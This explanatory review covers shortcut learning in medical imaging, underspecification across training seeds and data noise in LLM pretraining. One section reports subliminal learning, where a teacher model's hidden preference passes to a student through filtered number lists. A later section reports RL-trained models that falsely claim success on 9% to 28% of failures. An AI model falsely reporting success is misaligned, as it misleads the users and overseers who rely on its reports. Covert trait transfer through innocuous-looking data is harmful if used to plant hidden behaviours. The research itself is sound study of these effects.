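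A label can also mislead without being plainly wrong. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the one used for the other hospitals' labels. Zech and colleagues think this helped produce the 34.2% rate, so the difference in labelling may have made the hospital a stronger cue for pneumonia.

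D'Amour and colleagues describe stratified evaluation as a way to check how a model performs on a group missing from its training data. It divides the test set by a feature such as skin type and scores each part separately. This works only if the test set includes enough people from the group. If the group was already missing before the data was split into training and test sets, someone has to collect new cases.

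A model can also learn a shortcut when its training data has too few examples of some situation. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many of the NIH images labelled with a collapsed lung show the tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network trained on too few untreated patients may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung, and then miss patients in an emergency department who still need treatment.

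### When data and chance act together

Large training runs for language models sometimes diverge: the loss climbs and does not come back down. Developers have long suspected that faulty web text, such as hash codes and other nearly random strings, is a cause. Zhang, Garg and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) by adding random tokens to clean text. They trained 20 models per setting, each with a different seed, and counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps.

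None of the 20 runs on clean text diverged at any model size studied, though 20 successful runs are still consistent with a failure rate of about 10%. With 15% noise, two of four example runs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters diverged, although the four runs differed only in the seed. The noise made divergence more likely, and the seed determined which runs diverged.

Failures were more common with more noise and in larger models, especially deeper ones. A model with 35 layers diverged in 3 of 20 runs with only 5% noise, and in none on clean text. This difference would be weak evidence by itself (p = 0.23), but the same trend appears across many settings.

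Noise made of random tokens from a set of five did much more damage than noise drawn from the full vocabulary of 200,000, and the choice of those five made little difference. This may explain why an earlier study that used the full vocabulary found little harm.

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to tell bad data from a learning rate that is too high. They looked at attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others. After 1,000 steps, settings with noisy data became unstable once the largest score passed about 1,800, while settings with high learning rates did so at about 4,000. A developer whose run fails can use this to decide whether to clean the data or lower the learning rate. However, all the noise in these experiments was artificial, and the models did not normalise the inputs to attention, a common way to stabilise training, so the failure rates may not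 apply to other training setups.

Training data can also pass on a trait that no reader would find in it. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything but numbers. A "student" model trained on about 10,000 of the remaining lists becomes more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

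Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting as the same model. A simplified calculation shows why. Let θ₀ be their shared parameters and Δ the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On an input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) measures how the output responds to each parameter. One training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by

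step = η · J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ

and the overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

Δ · step = η · ‖J(x)Δ‖²

When a student model starts from the same model as its teacher, a small training step that imitates the teacher can move the student towards the teacher's trait or leave it no closer, but can't move it away. This holds for any training example, even a list of numbers. If the student starts from a different model, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, and reducing those differences need not move it towards the trait. The result assumes a single small step and a teacher whose parameters have changed, so it applies only loosely to a teacher that was just given an instruction.

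In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the shared starting point matters. They used versions of Pythia, a small open language model, that differed in their initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. The control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

| What the two base models share | Students that named the animal more than every control did | Median gain among those students |
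|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

In these models, the trait passed from teacher to student much more strongly when both started from the same model, but it could also pass when they did not. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. When the student instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for every next token, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

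The numbers were also more closely related to the trait than they looked. Tang and colleagues replaced them with random numbers that kept only the teacher's tendency to produce some numbers more often than others. Students trained on these still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia family of models and 5% to 36% in the OLMo family.

Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the teacher's lists of numbers mattered much more than the seed used to train the student, so two lists from the same teacher can have quite different effects. The effect also depends on the prompt. In one setting, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as training, but in 12.9% without that instruction.

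Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on LoRA, a way of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model instead of all its weights, because the effect disappeared when they trained every weight. But Tang and colleagues found it after training every weight in Pythia. The effect therefore does not always require LoRA, although it may in the larger models that Nief and colleagues used.

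### Whether more and broader data help

More data of the same kind can't remove shortcuts, although people often argue that shortcuts come from small, narrow datasets and will disappear as datasets grow. In the ink example, a larger training set would only make the model's estimate of the misleading factor of 10 more precise.

Broader data can help if it breaks the link between the cue and the answer. When Zech and colleagues gave both hospitals the same pneumonia rate, the gap between scores on held-out images and scores at Indiana almost vanished, though the number of images did not increase. Pooling the hospitals at their natural rates may also have helped. The pooled network scored 0.815 at Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on one hospital, but these differences are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The pooled network also produced the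 misleading held-out score of 0.931, so adding a hospital can improve a model while making its held-out score less trustworthy.

Foundation models, large networks that learn from broad collections of data before someone adapts them to particular tasks, can also learn defects from that data. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten that process images of tissue. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from, which affects the staining and other details of the image's appearance. Only one encoded biological features more strongly than the centre, and only slightly. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer type for another, the errors were traced to images of other cancer types from the same centre.

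*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes a benchmark of 20 pathology models on 99,392 image patches from 34 centres. Several models still grouped images more by centre than by biology. The review notes that a model may encode the hospital without relying on it, but when the benchmark deliberately linked centres to diagnoses in the training data, errors rose as the technical cues became more available. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that models in which biological features were more dominant lost less accuracy to shortcuts, though every model tested had some images on which misleading features outweighed the biological ones.

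Models that read both images and text can take another shortcut by answering from the wording of the question instead of the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that benchmark accuracy overstates how much these models use the image. One direct check is to remove the evidence from the image and ask again. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) reports that the answers stay the same, which means they probably did not depend on the lesions.

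Developers can also try to remove a cue they know about. The 2026 review describes a method that filters hospital information out of the features of UNI, one of the pathology models. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, close to guessing, while the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The method requires a record of which hospital each image came from, and it can also remove information about real differences between the hospitals' patients.

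Collecting images from more hospitals doesn't stop a model from relying on a cue that is present at all of them. Hospitals everywhere use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so a network that detects tubes instead of the condition could do well at every hospital in a large study. The training and test data would need to include X-rays taken before treatment, when no tube is present.

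## Models with the same test score that behave differently

Unlike a shortcut that raises the held-out score, some faults appear in only some runs of a training recipe, even though all the runs score about the same. D'Amour and colleagues attribute many of these faults to underspecification.

More formally, let R(f) be the expected loss of a model f on new examples from the same source as the training data. The models that tie for the best result form the set

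F* = { f : the recipe can return f, and R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

where R_min is the lowest expected loss the recipe can reach and ε is a difference too small to matter. The held-out test estimates R and nothing else. It gives a developer no reason to prefer one member of F* to another, even if only a few of them would work in a new setting.

Models that fit their training data equally well can still get different test scores. The CIFAR-10 classifiers that Das and colleagues trained all fitted their training examples, but their scores differed on an ordinary test.

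Underspecification can occur without a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts therefore determine that difference but not β or D separately. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the growth rate is 0.2 per day, and with β = 0.7 and D = 2 it is also 0.2. The largest share of the population infected at one time is

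peak = 1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

which gives 30% for the first pair and 4.5% for the second. When a program fits β and D to early counts in small steps, its forecast depends on the value of D at which the search began. A separate measurement of how long patients stay infectious would settle the matter, but a more exact count of early cases would not.

### When two cues tie

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of photographs in which cars usually appear in cities and birds in nature. A model can label them by the shape of the object or by the background. Suppose, for simplicity, that each model uses only one of these cues. The background gives the correct label for 98% of the training photographs but only 60% of users' photographs. Shape is equally accurate on both. The table compares a training set in which shape is less accurate than the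 background, perhaps because many objects are blurred, with one in which the two cues are equally accurate.

| | Held-out accuracy using shape | Held-out accuracy using background | What training returns | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural failure | 95% | 98% | Background models only | 60% for every seed |
| Underspecification | 98% | 98% | Some of each | 98% or 60%, depending on the seed |

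If half the runs in the second row rely on the background, average accuracy in use is 79%, but no single model scores near that. In real training, the split may be uneven because a network may learn one cue more easily than the other. If a share q of runs relies on the background, the average is 98 − 38q percent. Real models also combine cues, so their scores can fall anywhere between the extremes.

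The two conditions need different remedies. Forcing the models to use shape lowers held-out accuracy by three points in the structural case but does not lower it in the underspecified case. D'Amour and colleagues therefore expect that developers can often correct underspecification without lowering the held-out score. Trying more seeds works only when shape and background predict the label equally well. In that case, if each run has an even chance of using shape, the probability that ten runs all use the background is about one in a thousand.

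### The argument and its premises

The case for worrying about underspecification rests on four premises:

1. One recipe can return many models that tie on the held-out test.
2. Those models differ on inputs that are rare or absent in the training data.
3. People bring such inputs to the model once it is in operation.
4. Developers choose among models by held-out score.

If all four are true, choices that nobody considered important, such as the seed, partly determine how a product behaves. Their effect is larger when the models differ more on unusual inputs and when those inputs are more common. The same reasoning could apply to behaviour that the score doesn't measure, such as whether a language model reports that it failed at a task.

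### Retraining experiments since 2019

In an early large experiment, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT. Only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small final classifier changed.

On held-out examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then used a stress test called HANS, which targets the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. That rule fails on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped in this way, where guessing would have given 50%, accuracy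 ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points.

The same 100 models also almost always made the same mistake when the first sentence was in the passive voice. They wrongly predicted that sentences like "The senators were helped by the managers" imply "The senators helped the managers", and their accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 4%. The same training procedure can therefore produce some failures that depend on the seed and others that do not, and someone who tested only one model could not tell them apart.

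*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the models that did fairly well on word-overlap pairs lie in one valley of the loss surface and those that failed lie in another. Sorting the 100 models by valley gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by score.

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same pattern in several fields. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 50 different seeds. They also fine-tuned a larger model, BiT, 30 times from the same pretrained starting point. They stress-tested the models on ImageNet-C, which distorts the standard test photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation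 across runs in brackets. The ImageNet-C results are for the strongest distortions.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated photographs, ResNet-50 accuracy varied about 24 times as much as on the standard test. Independent chance errors on 50,000 photographs would produce a spread of at most 0.2 points, so these models really differ. On other tests the extra variation was small. On ObjectNet, ResNet-50 accuracy varied only about twice as much as on the standard test.

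The ten retinal classifiers in the same paper, whose scores diverged on an unseen type of camera, also differed in calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients it rates at 30% risk have the disease. Two of the ten models had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A referral threshold chosen for the familiar cameras could therefore work on the new camera for one model but not the other.

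D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 models had similar held-out scores, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. The researchers then tested, for many professions, whether each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The difference between the two ratings followed the real share of women in each profession more closely in some models (a correlation of 0.7) than in others (0.3). A model's held-out score was a poor guide to how strong that correlation was (a rank correlation of 0.21).

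Such differences could affect individual patients. D'Amour and colleagues tested fifteen models that predicted from hospital records whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. The models used three network designs, with five seeds each, and had similar held-out scores. When the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests unrelated to the diagnosis, performance fell and the models' scores differed more. The changes reversed many decisions in two models that differed only in the seed, but the reversed decisions were mostly for different patients or at different times in each model.

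The effect can also occur without neural networks or different random seeds. In another of the paper's experiments, 1,000 linear models predicted eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that one can substitute for another, and each model used a different selection. The models were about equally accurate on British participants in a health study, but their accuracy varied much more on participants whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the models' accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135.

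*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found the same pattern in a language model that transcribes speech. Across six seeds, word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook recordings from the training source, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. A developer who chose the seed with the best audiobook score would have picked the worst one for Common Voice. This would happen by chance one time in six if the two scores were unrelated, so it is only weak evidence that better audiobook scores go with worse results elsewhere.

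### How much of the variation is noise

Differences between seeds on a held-out test could be mostly due to the test's limited size. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, checked this by training a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times and splitting the test images into two halves. The models that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. The best model on the first half was no better than average on the second.

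Jordan also estimates how much models would differ on an unlimited supply of pictures from the same source. Suppose a share pᵢ of the runs gets picture i wrong. Even if every error were an independent flip of a biased coin, scores on a test of m pictures would still vary a little. Subtracting that part gives

true variance ≈ observed variance − (1/m²) · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

On CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points. The coin flips alone would produce 0.145, which puts the true standard deviation at about 0.03. For 1,000 smaller ResNets trained on ImageNet, the observed standard deviation was 0.118 points and the true one was 0.034.

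This result weakens the case for choosing the seed with the highest score. It also strengthens the first premise of the argument, because the models' performance is even closer than their raw scores suggest. Noise doesn't explain the differences on shifted data. After the same correction, Jordan found a spread of 0.179 points on ObjectNet and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of object. The spread was only 0.071 on a new set of photographs collected to match ImageNet.

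These differences are still small in absolute terms. With a spread of 0.257 points, the best and worst of 50 models would typically differ by slightly more than one point on sketches. The range in the experiment by McCoy and colleagues is much larger because their test isolates one grammatical pattern, whereas a broad test averages over many.

Repeated training runs can also produce models that differ in ordinary test performance. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The true spread in scores between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Some runs of the larger model were really worse than others on ordinary inputs, so choosing by held-out score would have helped. A developer can detect this kind of unstable training without a stress test.

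### Whether language models converge

Language models learn from such broad text that different seeds might lead to nearly the same model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but two runs of the largest model ended with unusually low accuracy. Both had sudden jumps in the loss during training, which a developer would notice.

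Agreement on individual answers was much weaker. van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If two models choose each of four options equally often, they agree by chance 25% of the time, so a κ of 0.5 means that they give the same answer about 62% of the time. Models with equal accuracy therefore gave different answers to many questions, even on standard benchmarks.

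They also give a reason to doubt some of the evidence about stereotypes. Their models' scores on gender-bias benchmarks varied a great deal, and they suspect that small or badly written tests caused this, rather than real differences in bias. The BERT results could have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues partly address it by showing that models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar gender correlations. This suggests lasting differences between the pretrained models, though a different set of test sentences might rank them differently.

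Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds at each size from the same collection. Instead of comparing chosen answers, they compared the full probabilities that two models p and q assign to every possible next token s, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σₛ p(s) · log( p(s) / q(s) )

The divergence is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities. It changed little for the first 16 training steps, while the models treated all tokens as about equally likely. It then fell sharply until about step 256, as every model learned how common each token is. It rose steeply from then until about step 2,000, because the models were learning to use context in different ways. After that it slowly declined. The larger models became similar again faster, while the smallest models ended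 with about the same divergence as they started with.

These results count against any claim that seeds produce entirely different language models, and they suggest that size helps models converge. However, the largest model had only 410 million parameters, so the trend may not hold for the far larger models that people use now. Fehlauer and colleagues also tested on text from the same source as the training data, where the argument already implies that models will be alike. Even there, the models converged on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but ended training further apart on rare words than they had started. This fits the premise that models differ most where the training data provide the least information.

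### When the differences reach users

A difference on a stress test matters only if users supply similar inputs. The ResNet-50 result on heavily pixelated pictures has little bearing on real products, because nobody is likely to deploy a classifier that gets 80% of its photographs wrong. A camera that the models were not trained on is a more realistic problem. Two models may have almost the same overall accuracy but differ on photographs from that camera, and the worse model's extra errors would all affect the patients photographed with it.

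Many developers run other tests and do not choose a model by its held-out score alone. The held-out score is useful for comparing models trained with different recipes. BiT beat ResNet-50 by about 10 points on the standard test and by 26 on ObjectNet. The score was much less useful for comparing models trained with the same recipe. For both ResNet-50 and BiT, its correlation with performance on the ImageNet-C distortions was weak and compatible with zero. BiT's results on ObjectNet were a partial exception, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Teney and colleagues conclude that a score on familiar data cannot identify the best model for shifted data unless the developer also assumes something about how the two are related.

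### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests that match the requirements of a particular use. They applied a stratified test, which scores each subgroup separately, to ten classifiers of skin conditions. Accuracy on one skin type, with 798 photographs, varied between models more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). But they tested four skin types, and the probability of at least one such result by chance is about 11%, so this is only weak evidence. The least common skin type had 109 photographs, too few to learn much from.

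Differences in subgroup gaps between seeds can also mislead, because they may mostly reflect differences in overall accuracy. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* reports that the gap between speakers with different accents varied strongly with the seed, but had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall error rate. Controlling for overall accuracy left only 4% of that variation, so the seeds had mostly made the model better or worse at transcription in general. This doesn't explain the variation in the gap between genders, which had a correlation close to zero with overall error.

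A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as pictures from a new camera or with added blur. Its main limit is that a model's score on one shift is a poor predictor of its score on another. The 100 BERT models' scores on different language stress tests were mostly weakly correlated. For images, Jordan found that networks' scores on one shifted set explained less than 1% of the variation in their scores on another, except for two sets that both contain drawings, where the figure was 14%.

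A contrastive test uses matched pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and checks whether the output changes when it should not. Winkler and colleagues, for example, photographed moles with and without ink. These tests can isolate a single cue, but the tester has to be sure that the change is irrelevant. That is less clear in the kidney experiment, because kidney function varies somewhat over the day, and a good model's output might correctly change with the recorded time.

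Results from all three kinds of test apply to the trained model that was tested, not to the training procedure that produced it. A company that retrains its product every month needs to repeat the tests every month, because the next run may produce a different member of F*. Someone also has to think of each failure before testing for it.

### Ensembles

Averaging several models usually improves the held-out score, but it may not remove the effect of the seed. Suppose, in the example with two cues, that 11 models vote on each photograph and six of them use the background. Whenever the cues conflict, those six outvote the other five, so the ensemble scores 60% in use, while each of the other five would score 98% alone. If each model is equally likely to use either cue, the ensemble has the same 50% chance of failure as a single model. D'Amour and colleagues likewise warn that averaging over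 F* is not guaranteed to do better on stress tests than choosing one model carefully.

Disagreement within an ensemble is a useful warning that a prediction may be wrong. Pairs of ResNet-50 models disagreed on 24.5% of standard ImageNet photographs from the categories that ObjectNet also covers, and on 50.9% of the ObjectNet photographs. A system could send inputs to a person for review when its models disagree. Disagreement doesn't show which answer is right, and it gives no warning of a structural failure, in which every model makes the same mistake. Running several models also takes more computation than running one.

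### Constraints on training

A developer who knows which cue is wrong can try to keep the model from using it. In a preliminary test, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, and its held-out performance did not change, which is consistent with the argument that a model can do equally well without such a cue. A cue that is part of a photograph or a sentence is harder to remove.

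Teney and colleagues have a method for finding the alternatives without naming a cue in advance. They train several models together and penalise them for relying on the same features. The gradient ∇f(x) measures how much the output would change with each part of the input x, such as each pixel. For every pair of models, the penalty is

cos²( ∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x) )

which is 1 if both respond to the same features in the same proportions and 0 if their gradients are at right angles. By itself, this penalty could produce models that differ only in how they respond to meaningless patterns of pixels. A second penalty therefore keeps each gradient close to the kinds of variation that occur in natural images.

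In a test with questions about pictures, three models trained this way gave the same answers to most training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the picture. The method can find a cue that ordinary training would have missed, and it can combine features from several models into a single model. But someone must still choose which features to keep, using examples from the new setting or knowledge of the task.

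McCoy and colleagues suggest building models with stronger built-in assumptions about language, so that fewer solutions score equally well in training. They also suggest adding more training examples of the sentence types where grammar and word overlap lead to different answers. Both changes require someone to know which distinctions will matter. If a new assumption is wrong for the task, or the added examples contain a misleading cue of their own, models trained from every seed may learn the same fault.

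## Behaviour that the reward leaves to chance

Developers often teach language models to program and do mathematics with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final result and nothing else. In a common method, GRPO, the model answers each question several times and the program compares the answers with one another. Suppose there are eight answers, and answer i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a simple version of GRPO, the credit for answer i is

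Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r₈) / 8

Training makes the words of an answer more likely if its credit is positive and less likely if its credit is negative. If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. A wrong answer gets the same −0.25 whether it ends by admitting failure or by falsely claiming success. Models that report their failures very differently can therefore earn the same reward, which makes this a case of underspecification.

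### How closely the scores agree

Several teams repeated this kind of training and got nearly the same score each time. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, trained a model three times and tested it on tasks such as fixing software. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models on competitive programming problems, using three seeds for each of three versions of the reward. *MLToolBench* (2026) covers agents that develop machine learning models. The table compares these results with the spread Verma measured.

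| Source | Parameters | Standard deviation of the score between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Raoof and colleagues | 8 billion | 0.8 points on the main benchmarks, 1.0 on others |
| Zheng and colleagues | 32 billion | At most about 0.5 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7 billion | 0.7 to 1.0 points |
| *MLToolBench* | 35 billion | 1.0 points |
| Verma | – | About 5 points |

The runs by Raoof and colleagues were not exact repeats, because they saved the models at different training steps and used a different learning rate in one run. Those changes would normally widen the spread, so exact repeats might agree even more closely. The agreement is between averages over several benchmarks. On one of them, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the three models scored between 8.6% and 13.5%. Retesting a single model was enough to change its score by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks.

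With only three runs, a measured standard deviation of 1 point is compatible with a true one of about 6. Still, it is unlikely that all these teams measured a small spread by chance, and scores in this kind of training seem to depend much less on the seed than the simulated robots' scores did. One probable reason is that every run starts from the same pretrained model, which can already do some of the tasks. Verma's result shows that runs do not always agree closely.

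Even in these experiments, how models failed could vary more than how often they succeeded. When the reward required a program to pass every test, the overall score in the 32-billion-parameter runs by Zheng and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On hard problems, the share of programs that crashed or gave wrong output was 49.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Changing the reward had a larger effect. When the reward used only tests with small inputs, that share fell to 37.5%, and the share of programs that ran out of time or memory rose from 8.7% to 17.3%.

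### Twenty models that admit failure at different rates

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested whether a behaviour that is not part of the reward is as repeatable as the score. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A program can check every answer, so there is no doubt about which attempts failed.

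The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 865 correct solutions and 135 examples of a long search that ends with an accurate report of failure. They then ran 300 steps of outcome-based reinforcement learning 20 times, each with a different seed. They sampled 480 answers from each finished model and measured what share of its failed attempts contained an admission of failure.

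The share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.34 and 0.49 across the 20 models, while the share of failures admitted ranged from 0.26 to 0.90. The standard deviations were 0.047 and 0.185, a ratio of 3.9 (95% interval 2.6 to 5.5). A model's score was almost uncorrelated with how often it admitted failure (−0.03). The average share of failures admitted fell only slightly, from 68% before reinforcement learning to 63% across the 20 finished models, with ten of them above the starting level and ten below. Comparing only the averages would suggest that training had little effect on admissions.

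Sampling noise can't explain the range. Each model failed about 280 times, so if the answers were independent, sampling alone would give a standard deviation of about

√(0.63 · 0.37 / 280) ≈ 0.03

The choice of puzzles doesn't explain the variation either. The test used 20 puzzles on which the starting model had failed and reported the failure, but on 80 other puzzles the range was 0.12 to 0.88.

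The definition of an admission matters more. The main measure searches for phrases such as "unable to find", and human readers agreed with it on 44 of 48 answers. When Feng and colleagues counted a much broader set of statements as admissions, the standard deviation fell from 0.185 to 0.113. Some of the original spread therefore came from differences in wording, but the remaining spread was more than twice that in puzzles solved. Depending on the model, 9% to 28% of failures ended with a false claim of success instead of an admission.

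They repeated the experiment with other models, another training algorithm (PPO) and a second task, in which the model must find the shortest path through a small grid.

| Model and task | Runs | Share solved | Share of failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 0.34–0.49 | 0.26–0.90 |
| OLMo 1B, Countdown | 20 | 0.38–0.49 | 0.07–0.90 |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.00–0.99 |
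| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown with PPO | 8 | 0.23–0.26 | 0.67–0.81 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 19 | 0.15–0.56 | 0.00–0.77 |
| Qwen 32B, Countdown | 8 | 0.30–0.62 | 0.06–0.63 |

The evidence from the two largest models is weaker because their ability to solve the puzzles also varied a lot. At 7 billion parameters, admissions varied 2.3 times as much as the share solved. The 32-billion-parameter model was prompted to report failures rather than fine-tuned on failure reports, so the effect does not depend on that fine-tuning. The phrase search also missed many of this model's admissions, and a correction based on reading its answers gave a range of 0.17 to 1.00.

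Some models did not show the effect. Three runs of a distilled version of Qwen 1.5B, trained to imitate a stronger model, differed by only 0.08. Phi-4 admitted failure at a high rate in all three runs. Feng and colleagues treat these results as a sign that the instability is not universal, though three runs can easily miss a large spread.

### How the runs drift apart

Each training step in these experiments uses 32 answers, which the GPU can process one at a time, in smaller groups or all at once. Every grouping gives the same update mathematically, but the rounding differs. With the seed and data fixed, six groupings produced models that admitted between 19% and 85% of their failures and solved between 33% and 46% of the puzzles. The standard deviation of the six admission rates is about 25 percentage points, so rounding affected the admission rate at least as much as a new seed did. Repeating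 the same grouping gave identical results in all five attempts.

The differences can also arise late in training. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and resumed training from it ten times, changing only the random sampling of later answers. By step 300, the ten models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. This was the widest range in eight such tests. Four of the tests measured admissions, and the other four measured how often the model produced a codeword it had learned to use after failing. The median standard deviation across all eight was 10 percentage points, roughly half that of complete retraining.

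Across the 20 original runs, the spread grew from 0.06 at step 15 to 0.14 at step 150 and 0.185 at step 300. Like the agents in simulated robots, the models learned from their own answers, so small differences can compound. A model's rank at step 150 was only weakly correlated with its rank at step 300 (0.14).

The spread at step 300 may also be partly a matter of timing, with the runs at different points in the same decline. When Feng and colleagues continued three 1.5-billion-parameter runs to step 600, the models admitted 4%, 0% and 0% of their failures on the main measure. However, five 7-billion-parameter runs still ranged from 0% to 92% at step 600, so a shared decline does not fully explain the spread.

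The credit formula suggests another cause. Admissions occur only in failed answers, which receive negative credit whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers, so training makes an admission less likely along with the rest of the failed answer. Feng and colleagues tested this by exempting the admission from the negative credit. In three pairs of runs, the share of failures admitted rose by 0.19 on average, but three larger experiments with 15 to 20 pairs showed no clear change. Removing negative credit completely did not reduce the spread between runs, and it lowered the share of puzzles solved by about 6 points. Negative credit may affect how often a model admits failure, but it doesn't seem to explain why runs differ.

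In the fine-tuning examples, the failure report starts a new paragraph. When Feng and colleagues inserted a paragraph break after the last attempt, average admission rose from 0.71 to 0.83 and the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.156 to 0.069. Adding a message that the attempt was wrong made the runs no more alike. For this answer format, much of the difference between runs was in whether the model began a report at all, so a model that doesn't report its failure has not necessarily recognised and hidden it.

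### Why some unrewarded behaviour is stable

A behaviour that the reward ignores can remain stable, but one varied widely between training runs in an experiment by Feng and colleagues. They added the sentence "Thanks for the question." to a random half of the fine-tuning examples, so nothing in a puzzle determined whether it should appear. The starting model used the sentence in about half its answers. After reinforcement learning, the rate ranged from 0 to 0.90 across 20 runs.

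They then ended every prompt with "Marker: A" or "Marker: B" and fine-tuned the model to use the sentence only after marker A. All 20 runs followed the rule in at least 99.3% of answers. The reward did not depend on the sentence in either experiment, but the examples in the second tied it more firmly to a visible cue. Failure is probably a harder cue to learn than a printed letter, because the model has to recognise it from its own working.

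Meaning alone doesn't determine stability either. The standard deviation across 20 runs was 0.141 with one wording of the admission and 0.229 with another. It was 0.172 when the model had learned to mark its failures with "Roses are red, violets are blue" instead.

The three Greek models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained without reinforcement learning show a similar mixture of stable and variable behaviour. Their accuracy varied, although their language did not. The average length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Scores can therefore vary while some other behaviour stays stable.

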